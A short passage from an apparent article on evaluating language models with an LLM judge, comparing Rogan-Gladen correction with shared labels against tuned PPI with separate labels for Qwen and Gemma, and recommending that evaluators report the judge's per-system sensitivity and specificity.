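| Rogan-Gladen, one set of labels for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Tuned PPI, separate labels for each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Reusing the labels made the error far worse. The judge marked Qwen's answers much more accurately than Gemma's, and Rogan-Gladen divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which magnifies any mismatch when the judge is weak. That divisor was only 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.62 in the worked example. Even PPI with separate labels overstated the lead, although it ranked the better model first.

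Fiedler recommends that evaluators publish the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each system, with confidence intervals, and make weaker claims when these are low or differ between systems. Checking whether they differ requires some human labels from every system, which reduces the savings from reuse.
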